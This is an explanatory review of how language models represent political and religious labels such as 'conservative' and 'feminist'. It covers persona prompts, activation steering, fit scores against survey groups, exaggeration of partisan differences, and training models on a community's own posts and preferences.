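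The result for premises is weaker evidence that a model changes its stance. Someone whose views hadn't changed could agree both that immigration strains hospitals and that it helps the economy, but the scoring would count this as a shift. The paired terms keep the policy question the same, although "illegal" also adds a claim.

These findings mean that when a political group or a church gives a chatbot a persona in the system prompt, the user's own words may counteract it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested each signal separately, so their results don't show how a chatbot with conservative instructions responds to a user with progressive vocabulary.

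### What the label changes inside the model

A persona prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text. At each layer of the network, the activations for a word form a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where words with related meanings tend to be near each other.

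In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined how this space changes when the system prompt is "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They recorded the activations for 9,493 common words. They built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each by averaging the differences between the two words in ten pairs of opposites. They compared axes using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the axes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

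The liberal–conservative axis changed most. With no system prompt it was nearly unrelated to good–bad. Under the liberal persona "liberal" aligned with "good", with a cosine of 0.39, and under the conservative persona "conservative" did so at 0.47. The personas also differed in other ways:

- "Collective" aligned with "strong" (0.35) and "good" (0.29) under the liberal persona, but was almost unrelated to either under the conservative one.
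- "Hard" aligned with "good" at 0.29 under the conservative persona, and was unrelated to it under the liberal one.
- "Masculine" aligned weakly with "strong" and "good" under the conservative persona, whereas the liberal persona aligned "feminine" weakly with positive words.

Eight models from four families rearranged their axes in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. The changes also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between two simpler word models that Kozlowski and colleagues trained, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The match suggests that the eight models have learned a recognisable version of each label, but it is the version that broadcasters and campaigners use. That version probably leaves out the conflicted conservatives, since campaign emails aren't written for people with their mix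 of views. The prompts also named a party, which probably pulled the content further toward the campaigners' usage.

The rearrangement affects how the model represents disputed claims. Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple detectors to predict from the model's activations whether an action was morally acceptable, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. They then tested the detectors on positions that conservatives tend to hold on matters such as abortion and gun ownership. Depending on the detector, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. On ordinary moral questions, the detectors stayed accurate under both personas. However, the model rarely denied climate change, even when told to be a conservative Republican.

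### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering a model through its internal activity, also called activation steering, changes these same numbers without a label in the user's prompt. The basic formula is

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is a direction associated with a value, α is a number that sets the strength of the steering, and h' is the result, which the model uses in the rest of its computation. To find v, researchers commonly run the model with and without a prompt that emphasises the value and average the difference in activations over many questions. The label or value word may therefore still influence v, even though it is not in the final prompt.

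Directions for different values overlap, so pushing a model towards one value also pushes it towards others, an effect called spillover. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* measured spillover on questions about climate change, using four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. The overlap between such directions was 0.70 to 0.85, where 1 means identical.

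The paper's correction subtracts the overlap in advance. Suppose two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.7. Adding one unit of the first also moves the activations 0.7 units along the second. If the operator adds 1.96 units of the first and subtracts 1.37 of the second, the activations move one unit along the first and none along the second. With more values, the same calculation uses the inverse of the matrix of all the overlaps.

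The researchers then had another model compare steered and unsteered responses. They defined the net steering effect as the share of comparisons in which the steered response put more emphasis on the intended value, minus the average share for the other values (the spillover). In a small Llama model, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%, mostly by reducing spillover from 49.4% to 42.9%. Success on the intended value rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, which is weak steering given that chance would produce 50%. In a larger Llama model, the correction raised the net effect only from 1.0% to 3.4%.

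In the small model, corrected steering combined with a plain instruction to emphasise the value reached 27.7%, compared with 16.9% for the instruction alone. The combination may work less well when the prompt sets a political persona. Kozlowski and colleagues found that spillover under such a persona followed that persona's own arrangement of axes, so a correction calculated without the persona might miss some of it.

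### Why the same prompt works better on some models

Kim and colleagues compared how far ten models could be steered, mainly through prompts. They asked each model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of 32 values, rights and duties. The researchers had already estimated how strongly a set of texts expressed each value. A judge model ranked each answer against those texts to give it a score from −10 to 10.

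Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 were in the middle. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. Developers have since released newer models, so the order may have changed. Still, a community can't assume a prompt written for one model will work equally well on another.

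How far a prompt shifts a model's answers depends on the value as well as the model. Prompts hardly raised or lowered how much the models expressed conformity. They could make models express more hedonism but not much less. Security was already so prominent in the default answers that prompts mostly lowered it.

When Kim and colleagues set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target largely determined the answer, and instructions to reject other values mostly only weakened those values. If a prompt for a conservative chatbot lists tradition, liberty and self-reliance but stresses tradition most, the model will probably tell a mother of small children to stay at home.

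## How to measure which version of a label a model uses

To find out whose "feminist" a model has learned, a tester has to compare its answers with those of real people who claim the word. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the label and fix the exact prompt that contains it.
2. Name the reference groups that compete for the label, such as trans-inclusive and gender-critical feminists.
3. Choose questions on which those groups differ. Nearly all feminists support equal pay, so a question about it can't show whose version the model uses.
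4. Ask the model each question many times under the label and record how often it gives each answer.
5. Compare the model's distribution of answers with each group's.

Most published studies take their questions from national surveys and compare a label with its opposite, such as Democrat with Republican. They seldom compare different versions of the same label.

### The fit score

A common way to carry out the last step comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* For a question whose answers form a scale, the score is

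fit = 1 − W/(K − 1)

Here K is the number of answers on the scale, excluding refusals, and W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of answers. W is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move. On a five-point scale, moving 10% of the answers from "agree" to "strongly agree" requires 0.1 units of work, and moving them to "strongly disagree" requires 0.3. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat both moves alike. The distance is largest, at K − 1, when the two groups are entirely at opposite ends of the scale. The fit therefore runs from 0 to 1, and researchers average it over many questions.

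*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate the distance:

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(K − 1) − G(K − 1)|

F(k) is the share of the first group's answers that are at or below step k, and G(k) is the same share for the second group.

Suppose a tester tells a model to answer as a feminist and asks whether a women's refuge should admit trans women on the same terms as other women. The numbers in this example are invented.

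| Answer | Trans-inclusive feminists | Gender-critical feminists | Model told to be a feminist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Disagree | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Agree | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Strongly agree | 50% | 0% | 70% |

Adding up the shares from the top gives running totals of 0, 5, 15 and 50% for the trans-inclusive feminists, 50, 80, 90 and 100% for the gender-critical feminists, and 0, 0, 10 and 30% for the model. The model's distance from the trans-inclusive group is 0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.30, so its fit is 1 − 0.30/4 = 0.925. Its distance from the gender-critical group is 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.80, so its fit is 1 − 2.80/4 = 0.30.

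On this question, the model clearly uses the trans-inclusive version of "feminist". It is even further from gender-critical feminists than trans-inclusive feminists are, since the two groups are 2.50 apart.

A middling score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that always answered "neither" would have a fit of 0.65 with both groups, although only 10% of each group gave that answer. If the tester had pooled the groups in equal numbers and called them "feminists", this model would still have scored 0.65, while the model that closely matched one school would have scored 0.61. A tester should report the fit with each group separately, along with the score of the same model without the label. It also helps to split each reference group at random and compare the halves, because even two samples from the same group won't match perfectly.

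Refusals need to be handled separately because a model could decline to answer nine times out of ten and still score well on the tenth. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers but counts a refusal as an answer.

### How much a person's politics explains

A model can match a whole population's answers and still misjudge how the groups within it differ. Researchers can detect this with explained variance, the share of the variation in people's answers that their group membership accounts for. Statisticians call it eta squared:

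η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of liberals and conservatives answer a question on a four-point scale. Liberals average 3 and conservatives average 2, so each group's average is 0.5 from the overall average, and the variance between groups is 0.5² = 0.25. If the variance within each group is 0.75, politics explains 25% of the total variance. A model that answers 3 for every liberal and 2 for every conservative gets both averages right, but politics explains 100% of the variance in its answers.

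Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared explained variance in people's answers with that in answers from two versions of Claude and two of Llama. They gave the models profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and asked how each person would answer. Each profile listed seven facts, including age, race, party and political views. One question, similar to the case of the working mother, was whether it is much better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of home and family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers but 60–69% in the models'.

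The exaggeration was even greater for confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the real variation but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Across seven political categories, the share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the people running banks ranged only from 13% to 24%. Someone who asked one of these models what conservatives think of banks could wrongly conclude that confidence in banks depends heavily on politics.

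These two results are much larger than the typical one. Only three of the ten American questions had ordered answers that allowed the calculation. Across those questions and groupings such as sex, race and region, the median excess over real people was between about 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. The distortion seems to be worst for political identity, the grouping that matters most for political labels.

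Part of the excess may come from asking for a single answer. A forecaster who always named the most likely answer for each profile would give everyone with that profile the same answer, which would inflate explained variance. But the excess remained when Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of every answer instead. With that prompt, the more capable Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, had a median excess of 10 points, compared with 6 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same prompt also brought most of the models' overall distributions close to the American public's, so a tester who checked only the overall match would have missed the exaggeration.

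### Exaggerated parties

Psychologists have studied a similar error in people. Under the representativeness heuristic, people judge a group by the traits that set it apart, even when few of its members have them. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so people see red hair as typical of the Irish. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same error in models' beliefs about American political parties.

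They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, a survey that asks people to place themselves on a scale, usually of seven points, on matters such as health insurance. The survey also asks where the Democratic and Republican parties stand, and the researchers put this second question to six models. They then measured exaggeration with a number γ:

guessed position of a party = its supporters' average + γ × (its supporters' average − the other side's average)

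If γ is 0, the guess is accurate, and if it is positive, the guess places the parties further apart than they are. People's guesses had an average γ of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Republicans average 4.5 on a question and Democrats average 3.5, a γ of 0.44 means a guess of about 4.9 for Republicans, and a γ of 1.66 means a guess of about 6.2.

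All six models exaggerated more than people did, but the amount varied widely between questions. For half of the models, the standard deviation of γ was larger than its average, so their ranking means little. The models mostly exaggerated less on a questionnaire about moral values. They overstated how much Republicans care about loyalty and authority, but hardly distorted Republicans' concern about harm and purity.

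The comparison also mixes a party with its voters. The models placed "the Republican Party", while the researchers took the true position from people who call themselves Republicans. A party's platform and politicians may be further from the centre than its voters. The people who guessed faced the same ambiguity, so the gap between their γ and the models' is better evidence of exaggeration than the models' figures alone.

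Jeoung and colleagues also tried to correct the error with prompts that warned the models about the heuristic, asked them for reasons, or had them revise a first answer. Each method cut GPT-4's score by more than 70% on a measure of how far a model overstates a party's most distinctive answer. But the methods made little difference to Qwen 2.5 72B, which already scored lower than the real survey answers, and the warning made Llama 3 8B worse. A community would have to test such a prompt on its own model before relying on it.

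Real people also hold mixed views, like the conservatives who want more government spending. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mix their positions in the same way. They told about 40 models to answer as an American voter, with no party or ideology, and to support or oppose 46 policies. They scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each model's answers. A variance of 1 means an even mix, and 0 means every answer is on the same side.

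The median American voter had a variance of about 0.79, which corresponds to roughly 73% of answers on the same side. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models 0.60, or roughly 81%. On this measure the models look more like strong partisans, although the paper's abstract likens them to moderate voters whose strong views offset one another. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to represent ordinary holders of a label, because the models' answers were too consistently on one side even before the prompt mentioned a label.

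Post-training may make models more politically consistent. In the three model families that Aldahoul and colleagues examined, the base models mixed liberal and conservative answers at least as much as the median voter did, while the post-trained versions were as consistent as strong partisans. The post-trained models were much less consistent when they voted as judges on Supreme Court cases. There they agreed with the typical Democratic and Republican positions about equally often, perhaps because the description of a case rarely reveals which side is conservative. Models seem to be most consistent when a question's politics are obvious.

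### Which parts of a persona cause the exaggeration

A persona prompt often contains more than a label, and some of its lines matter much more than others. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from real respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. A full persona might describe a strong Democrat who voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump. The researchers first removed the lists of loves and hates, then the party, then the past vote, but kept milder statements such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal."

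Each layer affected different answers. When personas rated the parties from 0 to 100, the full versions overstated the gap between their own party and the other by 15 points. Removing only the loves and hates brought the gap down to its real value. The researchers had made those lists from the respondents' ratings of parties and other groups, so the persona nearly contained the answer.

With full personas, every simulated Democrat and Republican described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. Removing the loves and hates from the personas barely changed these judgements, which softened only when the line stating the party was removed too. An operator who tells a chatbot to be a "strong Republican" may therefore get contempt for Democrats without asking for it.

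Michailidis and colleagues then let 500 personas follow one another on a simulated version of Twitter. With full personas, hardly anyone followed a member of the other party. Cross-party following increased most when the researchers removed the party line as well as the loves and hates, and it moved toward the 21.5% that an earlier study found among American state legislators on Twitter. The researchers acknowledge that state legislators are a poor stand-in for ordinary users.

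None of the versions matched real people on everything. With all three layers removed, 46% of simulated Democrats said they would follow a Republican, whereas 33% of liberals followed conservatives in a real network of politically engaged Twitter users. The gap in ratings of the parties had also fallen below its real value. The researchers suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records someone's position whether or not she cares about it, but in a persona every position is always active. Adding a line about loving or hating soccer to the personas didn't reduce political polarisation.

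Much longer personas can do better if they tell a life story instead of listing positions. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had models invent tens of thousands of life stories by answering open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers then asked each invented person for their political party, age, education and other facts, and matched the stories to people in real surveys. They wanted the personas to answer as a group's own members would, not as outsiders expect them to.

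In a survey about the character of each party's members, real partisans' ratings differed by about 1.6 points. Mistral Small's ratings differed by about 0.1 when it had only a short profile that included the party, and by just over 1 when it had a life story. The Wasserstein distance from real answers fell from 0.174 to 0.080 for Democrats and from 0.215 to 0.136 for Republicans. Longer stories worked better than short ones. On another survey, rejecting contradictory answers reduced the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

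This is good evidence that a model can represent partisans better than its answers to a bare label suggest. It doesn't show that life stories correct exaggeration, because with short profiles these models made partisans too mild. Kang and colleagues used base models for the life stories, while the studies that found exaggeration mostly used finished chatbots. When the researchers gave GPT-4o, a finished model, summaries of the stories, it came close to the real average gap but made the people within each party too alike. Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the spread of answers within the groups, was 3.6 for GPT-4o's Democrats and 2.2 for real ones. The gains were also uneven, since an older method with shorter stories gave a closer match for Republicans simulated by Qwen 2.5 72B.

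### Few tests separate the schools within a label

All these studies compare opposing camps, mostly Democrats with Republicans or liberals with conservatives. Tests that distinguish between rival versions of the same label seem rare, and there may be no full test for feminism.

The closest example of a comparison between schools of feminism is probably *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025). Its preliminary test used prompts instructing GPT-4o to answer according to feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position shapes what they can know, and another prompt containing a whole text by the feminist theorist Donna Haraway. The main test dropped these prompts and kept only instructions to act as a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Comparing schools would also have required prompts for rival schools and answers from feminists who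 belong to them.

In *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) asked eight older models both to criticise and to defend indirectly sexist social media posts. The better models mostly appealed to care and equality when criticising the posts and to more traditional values when defending them. This contrast separates feminists from their opponents, but not necessarily liberal feminists from radical feminists, who could both condemn such a post as a violation of equality and still disagree about what to do.

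In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), researchers gave GPT-3 part of a speech in which Spain's equality minister said that the feminist and LGTBI movements were aligned. GPT-3's output contradicted her, stating that the LGTBI cause isn't feminist because it doesn't focus on equality. The researchers linked this to surveys in which an average of 44% of American respondents did not trust the women's movement. But those surveys cover the whole public, and some feminists also want to keep the two causes apart, so a single output can't show whether it reflects hostility to feminism or one side of a dispute among feminists.

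A test for "conservative" would be easier to build from existing data. Researchers could take survey respondents who call themselves conservative, divide them by their views on spending and social issues, and use the conflicted and constrained conservatives as two reference groups. For feminists, they would probably have to recruit members of each school, since few respondents to general surveys could be sorted by school.

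### What can distort the result

Forced-choice questions can make a model look more partisan than its users would find it. When Aldahoul and colleagues told models to answer as a voter and either support or oppose policies, every model's answers fell on the Democratic side. The researchers also let five models freely answer political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three other models rated between 64% and 80% of each model's responses as neutral, and the rest leaned liberal. The panel members often disagreed, so these percentages are rough.

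A choice between fixed answers also doesn't show the model's reasons. A model that favors banning pornography could be following a radical feminist argument or a religious one.

Small changes in a prompt can alter the answers too. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options changed about 10% of two Claude models' answers to the American questions, while repeating the same prompt changed only 1–3%. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instruction to answer as a voter and measured agreement between the old and new answers with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The average was about 0.7, which means that about 15% of the answers changed for a model that supports half the policies and opposes half. Their description of the models' positions as "essentially invariant" to the wording therefore seems too generous. One base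 model, Mistral Nemo, chose whichever option came first, and the researchers had to leave it out.

Nearly all the evidence about political labels comes from American surveys and two American parties. Researchers have used the fit score elsewhere, as in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, but a country's general public is not a reference group for a label. A label's meaning can also differ between countries. "Liberal" suggests support for an active government in the United States and for free markets in much of Europe, so a model that fits American liberals well could badly misrepresent a European liberal party.

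The choice of reference group can reverse the result. Aldahoul and colleagues had models vote on bills to compare them with members of Congress, and answer survey questions to compare them with ordinary voters. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in the first comparison and among the most liberal in the second. Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern. The two comparisons also used different questions and different roles in the prompts, so both rankings could be right, but publishing only one would give a misleading picture of both models.

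## Training a model on a community's own writing and preferences

A prompt that uses a label relies on the meaning the model has already learned for it. A community that wants the model to use a different meaning can train it on members' writing, which teaches it to imitate their posts, or on members' preferences between answers, which teaches it to favour the kind of answers they prefer. Researchers have mostly taken both kinds of data from social media, because few communities elsewhere leave such a large public record.

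### Training on members' posts

Continued training works like pretraining but uses the community's own posts. Nobody marks any post as good or bad, so the model picks up the community's slang and insults along with its opinions.

In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early model, on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They then had both models continue phrases such as "Dr. Fauci is a", which refers to the US government's best-known scientist during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%), while the Republican model's was "liar" (3.0%), with "hero" at 2.1%.

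To test the method, the researchers had each model write 1,000 short statements about each of 30 people and groups, including feminists and labour unions. Another program scored the statements as positive, neutral or negative. The scores matched a national survey on which party was warmer towards a person or group 97.3% of the time, or for about 29 of the 30, averaged over five training runs. Always answering "Democrats" would have been right for 21. A simple program that averaged the tone of the tweets mentioning each name was right for 28, as was GPT-3, a larger model, with the best of four prompts beginning "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican".

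Training therefore brought a small gain on an easy test, in which the models only had to identify the warmer party, not how much warmer it was. The models also copied much of their output from the training tweets. With the type of prompt that worked best, about 65% of the Republican model's statements and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in those tweets. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) proposes training similar models for states, metropolitan areas and congressional districts. Each of these models would have fewer tweets to learn from.

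Jiang and colleagues wanted to help each party understand the other. Neuman and Coleman (2026), in *The Third Ambition*, make a broader case for using language models to study human behaviour. A model that repeats its community's insults may be well suited to such research but would make a poor assistant.

GPT-4chan is the best-known example. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, trained the open model GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for hateful and extremist posts. The model reproduced the board's style, including its racism, sexism and homophobia. Kilcher then let it post on the board without telling the other users that it was a language model. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, restricted and then disabled access to the model. More than 300 technology experts signed a petition against what Kilcher had done.

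A subculture like /pol/ has no founding text and no authority that rules on its beliefs, so its posts are probably the best evidence of its values. But many users post to provoke, and training a model on their posts doesn't separate the sincere ones from the rest.

### A small add-on to a frozen model

Changing every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory, since the software must keep several extra numbers for each weight while it trains. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on called an adapter:

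W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

W is one of the model's frozen tables of weights, and W′ is the table the adapted model uses. Training changes only B and A, two much smaller tables. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and the constant α sets the strength of the adapter. B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter changes nothing.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together have only 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The adapter can change W in only 16 independent directions, but this is often enough to change a model's style and opinions. An operator can also keep one base model and load a different adapter for each community, such as a church or a political group.

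### Preference training with a community's name

An adapter can also learn from preferences. A common algorithm for this is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. If the data also records which community made the choice, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y⁺ | c, x) / p₀(y⁺ | c, x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | c, x) / p₀(y⁻ | c, x)] )

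- x is the question and c is the community's name.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before preference training began.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how much a given departure from the frozen copy counts.

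Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms inside the brackets are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β = 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, σ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the frozen copy to lower the loss by the same amount.

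Ordinary DPO leaves out c, the community's name. Suppose liberals and conservatives rank the same two answers about immigration in opposite orders, and the data contains both rankings equally often. The model then does best by not taking a side, because moving from neutral toward one ranking raises the loss on the other by more than it lowers the loss on the first. If one group supplied more of the rankings, the model would favor that group's answer. Including the community's name lets the model learn both rankings.

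In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on comments from subreddits, the forums that make up Reddit. They put the forum's name, such as "r/Conservative", in front of each question. They paired comments on the same post when the later one had at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one, because early comments have more time to collect votes. This gave them about 1.4 million pairs from 187 subreddits on politics, gender, finance, history and science.

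GPT-4 then compared answers and chose the one it predicted would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. It chose the answer from the model trained with names over the one from the model trained without them 59.7% of the time in politics, 62.3% in history, and 55% to 57% in the other subjects. Names made little difference when the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, except perhaps in history.

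The researchers also replaced the right subreddit's name with that of a random one on the same subject. Answers written under random names won 41.2% of comparisons with the originals in politics, and between 43.8% and 47.8% in other subjects. These figures are not far below 50%, which would mean the change of name had no effect, but the model had evidently learned something particular to each name. Some random names probably belonged to forums much like the right one, which would have made the effect look smaller.

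Other results from the study suggest that the names add little. Preference-trained models did about equally well with and without names when compared against a model that had only supervised fine-tuning with names. In politics, they won 62.0% of comparisons with names and 61.4% without. Kumar and colleagues also trained models to predict which of two comments had more upvotes. Including the name raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% in politics, and by at most 1.2 points elsewhere. Much of what these models learned about upvotes therefore seems to hold across forums on the same subject.

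Human raters preferred the answers from the model trained with names in 46.5% of cases and those from the model trained without names in 37.1%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was wider for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but the raters judged only 29 questions for that forum. Across the study, only 58% of the raters used the forum they were judging at least occasionally. The others browsed it for five to ten minutes before judging.

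### Rewarding a group's most common answer

Another option is to reward the model directly for giving a group's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with American survey questions, the model wrote out some reasoning and then an answer. It received a reward of 1 if the answer was the group's most common one and 0 otherwise.

Their algorithm has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two out of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes those two attempts more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

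For a Llama model, this method matched the accuracy of other kinds of fine-tuning with 25–30% of the survey examples, which could matter to a small community with few examples. The Llama model's final gain over supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to other models, since a Qwen model gained only 0.8 percentage points.

The reward also doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. A second model that saw only the Llama model's reasoning correctly inferred its answer 70.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% before the training. Zhang and colleagues read 20 mismatched cases from a separate set of moral dilemmas, and in all of them the reasoning presented more than one side. This suggests the reasoning had become more balanced, which is not necessarily bad. But a church that wants a chatbot to explain its teaching would have to reward the explanation too.

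### Candidate answers that hide disagreement

People can express a preference only between the answers they see. The answers in standard preference data usually take the same stance, largely because developers draw them from models that tend to repeat one view.

Suppose a model takes a secular view of a moral question in 95% of its answers and a traditional view in 5%. If a developer draws four answers independently, all four will be secular about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). In those cases, a traditional annotator can't choose the view she holds, so she picks the best-written secular answer, and the data set records this as her preference. Recruiting more traditional annotators would not solve the problem, because they would choose from the same answers.

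In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' answers. The team also found that existing ways of collecting preferences could not teach a model this variety, even along two of the main dimensions on which values differ around the world.

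Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which choosing one answer for a set makes similar answers less likely to be chosen. A developer can do this with a prompt, for instance by asking for a set of answers that reflect different values. In the team's tests, such simple prompts greatly improved how well models learned conflicting preferences. The team then used the approach to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the five countries.

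The data set's name may be misleading, because its annotators come from whole countries rather than from communities that chose a label. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers say they don't recommend steering models towards every preference people have. They see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step.

### How well models know thousands of forums

Training may be unnecessary if a model already knows a community well. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested 17 models on 12,149 examples from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a description of the community along with a post and, on average, four comments on it. There were four tasks:

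1. Choose the comment that the community preferred.
2. Predict how the community's approval was divided among the comments.
3. Name the community from a list, given the comments and how the approval was divided.
4. Write a comment as the community would.

The table gives results for eight of the models. For the second task, it shows how often each model identified the most popular comment, and how far its prediction was from the estimated split, where 0 is a perfect match. For the fourth task, it shows a rating based on comparisons by three judge models, one of which was GPT-4o itself.

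| Model | Preferred comment | Split: most popular comment | Split: distance | Naming the community | Writing: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 0.136 | 82.3% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 32.3% | 0.131 | 84.3% | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 34.5% | 0.114 | 82.2% | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 9.6% | 0.113 | 29.2% | 812 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 25.2% | 0.122 | 48.5% | 272 |
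| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 33.1% | 0.117 | 60.9% | 238 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3% | 32.2% | 0.183 | 73.8% | −57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 26.1% | 0.246 | 47.4% | −166 |

The best model chose the preferred comment 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores may be out of date. Lin and Wei write that accuracy on this task rises steadily with model size, but Qwen3 14B did better than Qwen3 32B.

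DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest distance of any model but picked the wrong comment as most popular nine times out of ten. It may have spread its predictions almost evenly, which would keep them fairly close to most splits without reflecting the community's preferences. It also had by far the best rating for writing, so writing like a community's members is evidently a different skill from predicting what they approve of.

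Several models identified the community well, but they relied mostly on topic and wording. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy without information on how the approval was divided. Models also did worse on small communities than on popular ones, so the groups with the most reason to train their own model may be the ones existing models handle worst. Giving a model conversations from a forum worked better than giving it a summary of the forum's values.

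Lin and Wei then trained a small Qwen model on their community data and had it predict individuals' answers to social surveys. Its predictions were better than those from a prompt listing each person's demographic traits, which is some evidence that training on community data teaches a model something useful outside Reddit.

### Adapters for religious traditions

Researchers have also trained separate adapters on different religious traditions, as in *Six Llamas* (2026). If two such adapters answer a moral question differently, the difference may come from the traditions or from chance, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random.

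If two identical adapters each call an action permissible 60% of the time, and a tester asks each of them once, their answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). On a long questionnaire of questions like this, two copies of the same model would appear to disagree about nearly half the questions. The tester would have to ask each question repeatedly to distinguish these chance differences from real ones.

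Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of how a Llama model handles ethical questions, describes an early set of answers, one for each of 17 prompts at each of six temperatures. According to the paper, the summary figures were similar at all six temperatures, but without repeated answers this can't establish that temperature makes no difference.

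Two adapters trained on the same scriptures can turn out different, because their starting weights and the order of the examples usually depend on a random seed. A tester therefore needs several adapters for each tradition, and should check that adapters from different traditions differ more than adapters from the same tradition do.

Two collections on Hugging Face allow this check. Tekparmak's *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters* contains 27 adapters, three for each of nine sets of examples. Most of the sets are based on religious traditions. Each has only about 90 lines, in which a devout person describes her diet, dress, prayer schedule, use of money and conduct. The lines never name the religion or state a value. The aim is to test whether teaching a model what devout people do changes its values.

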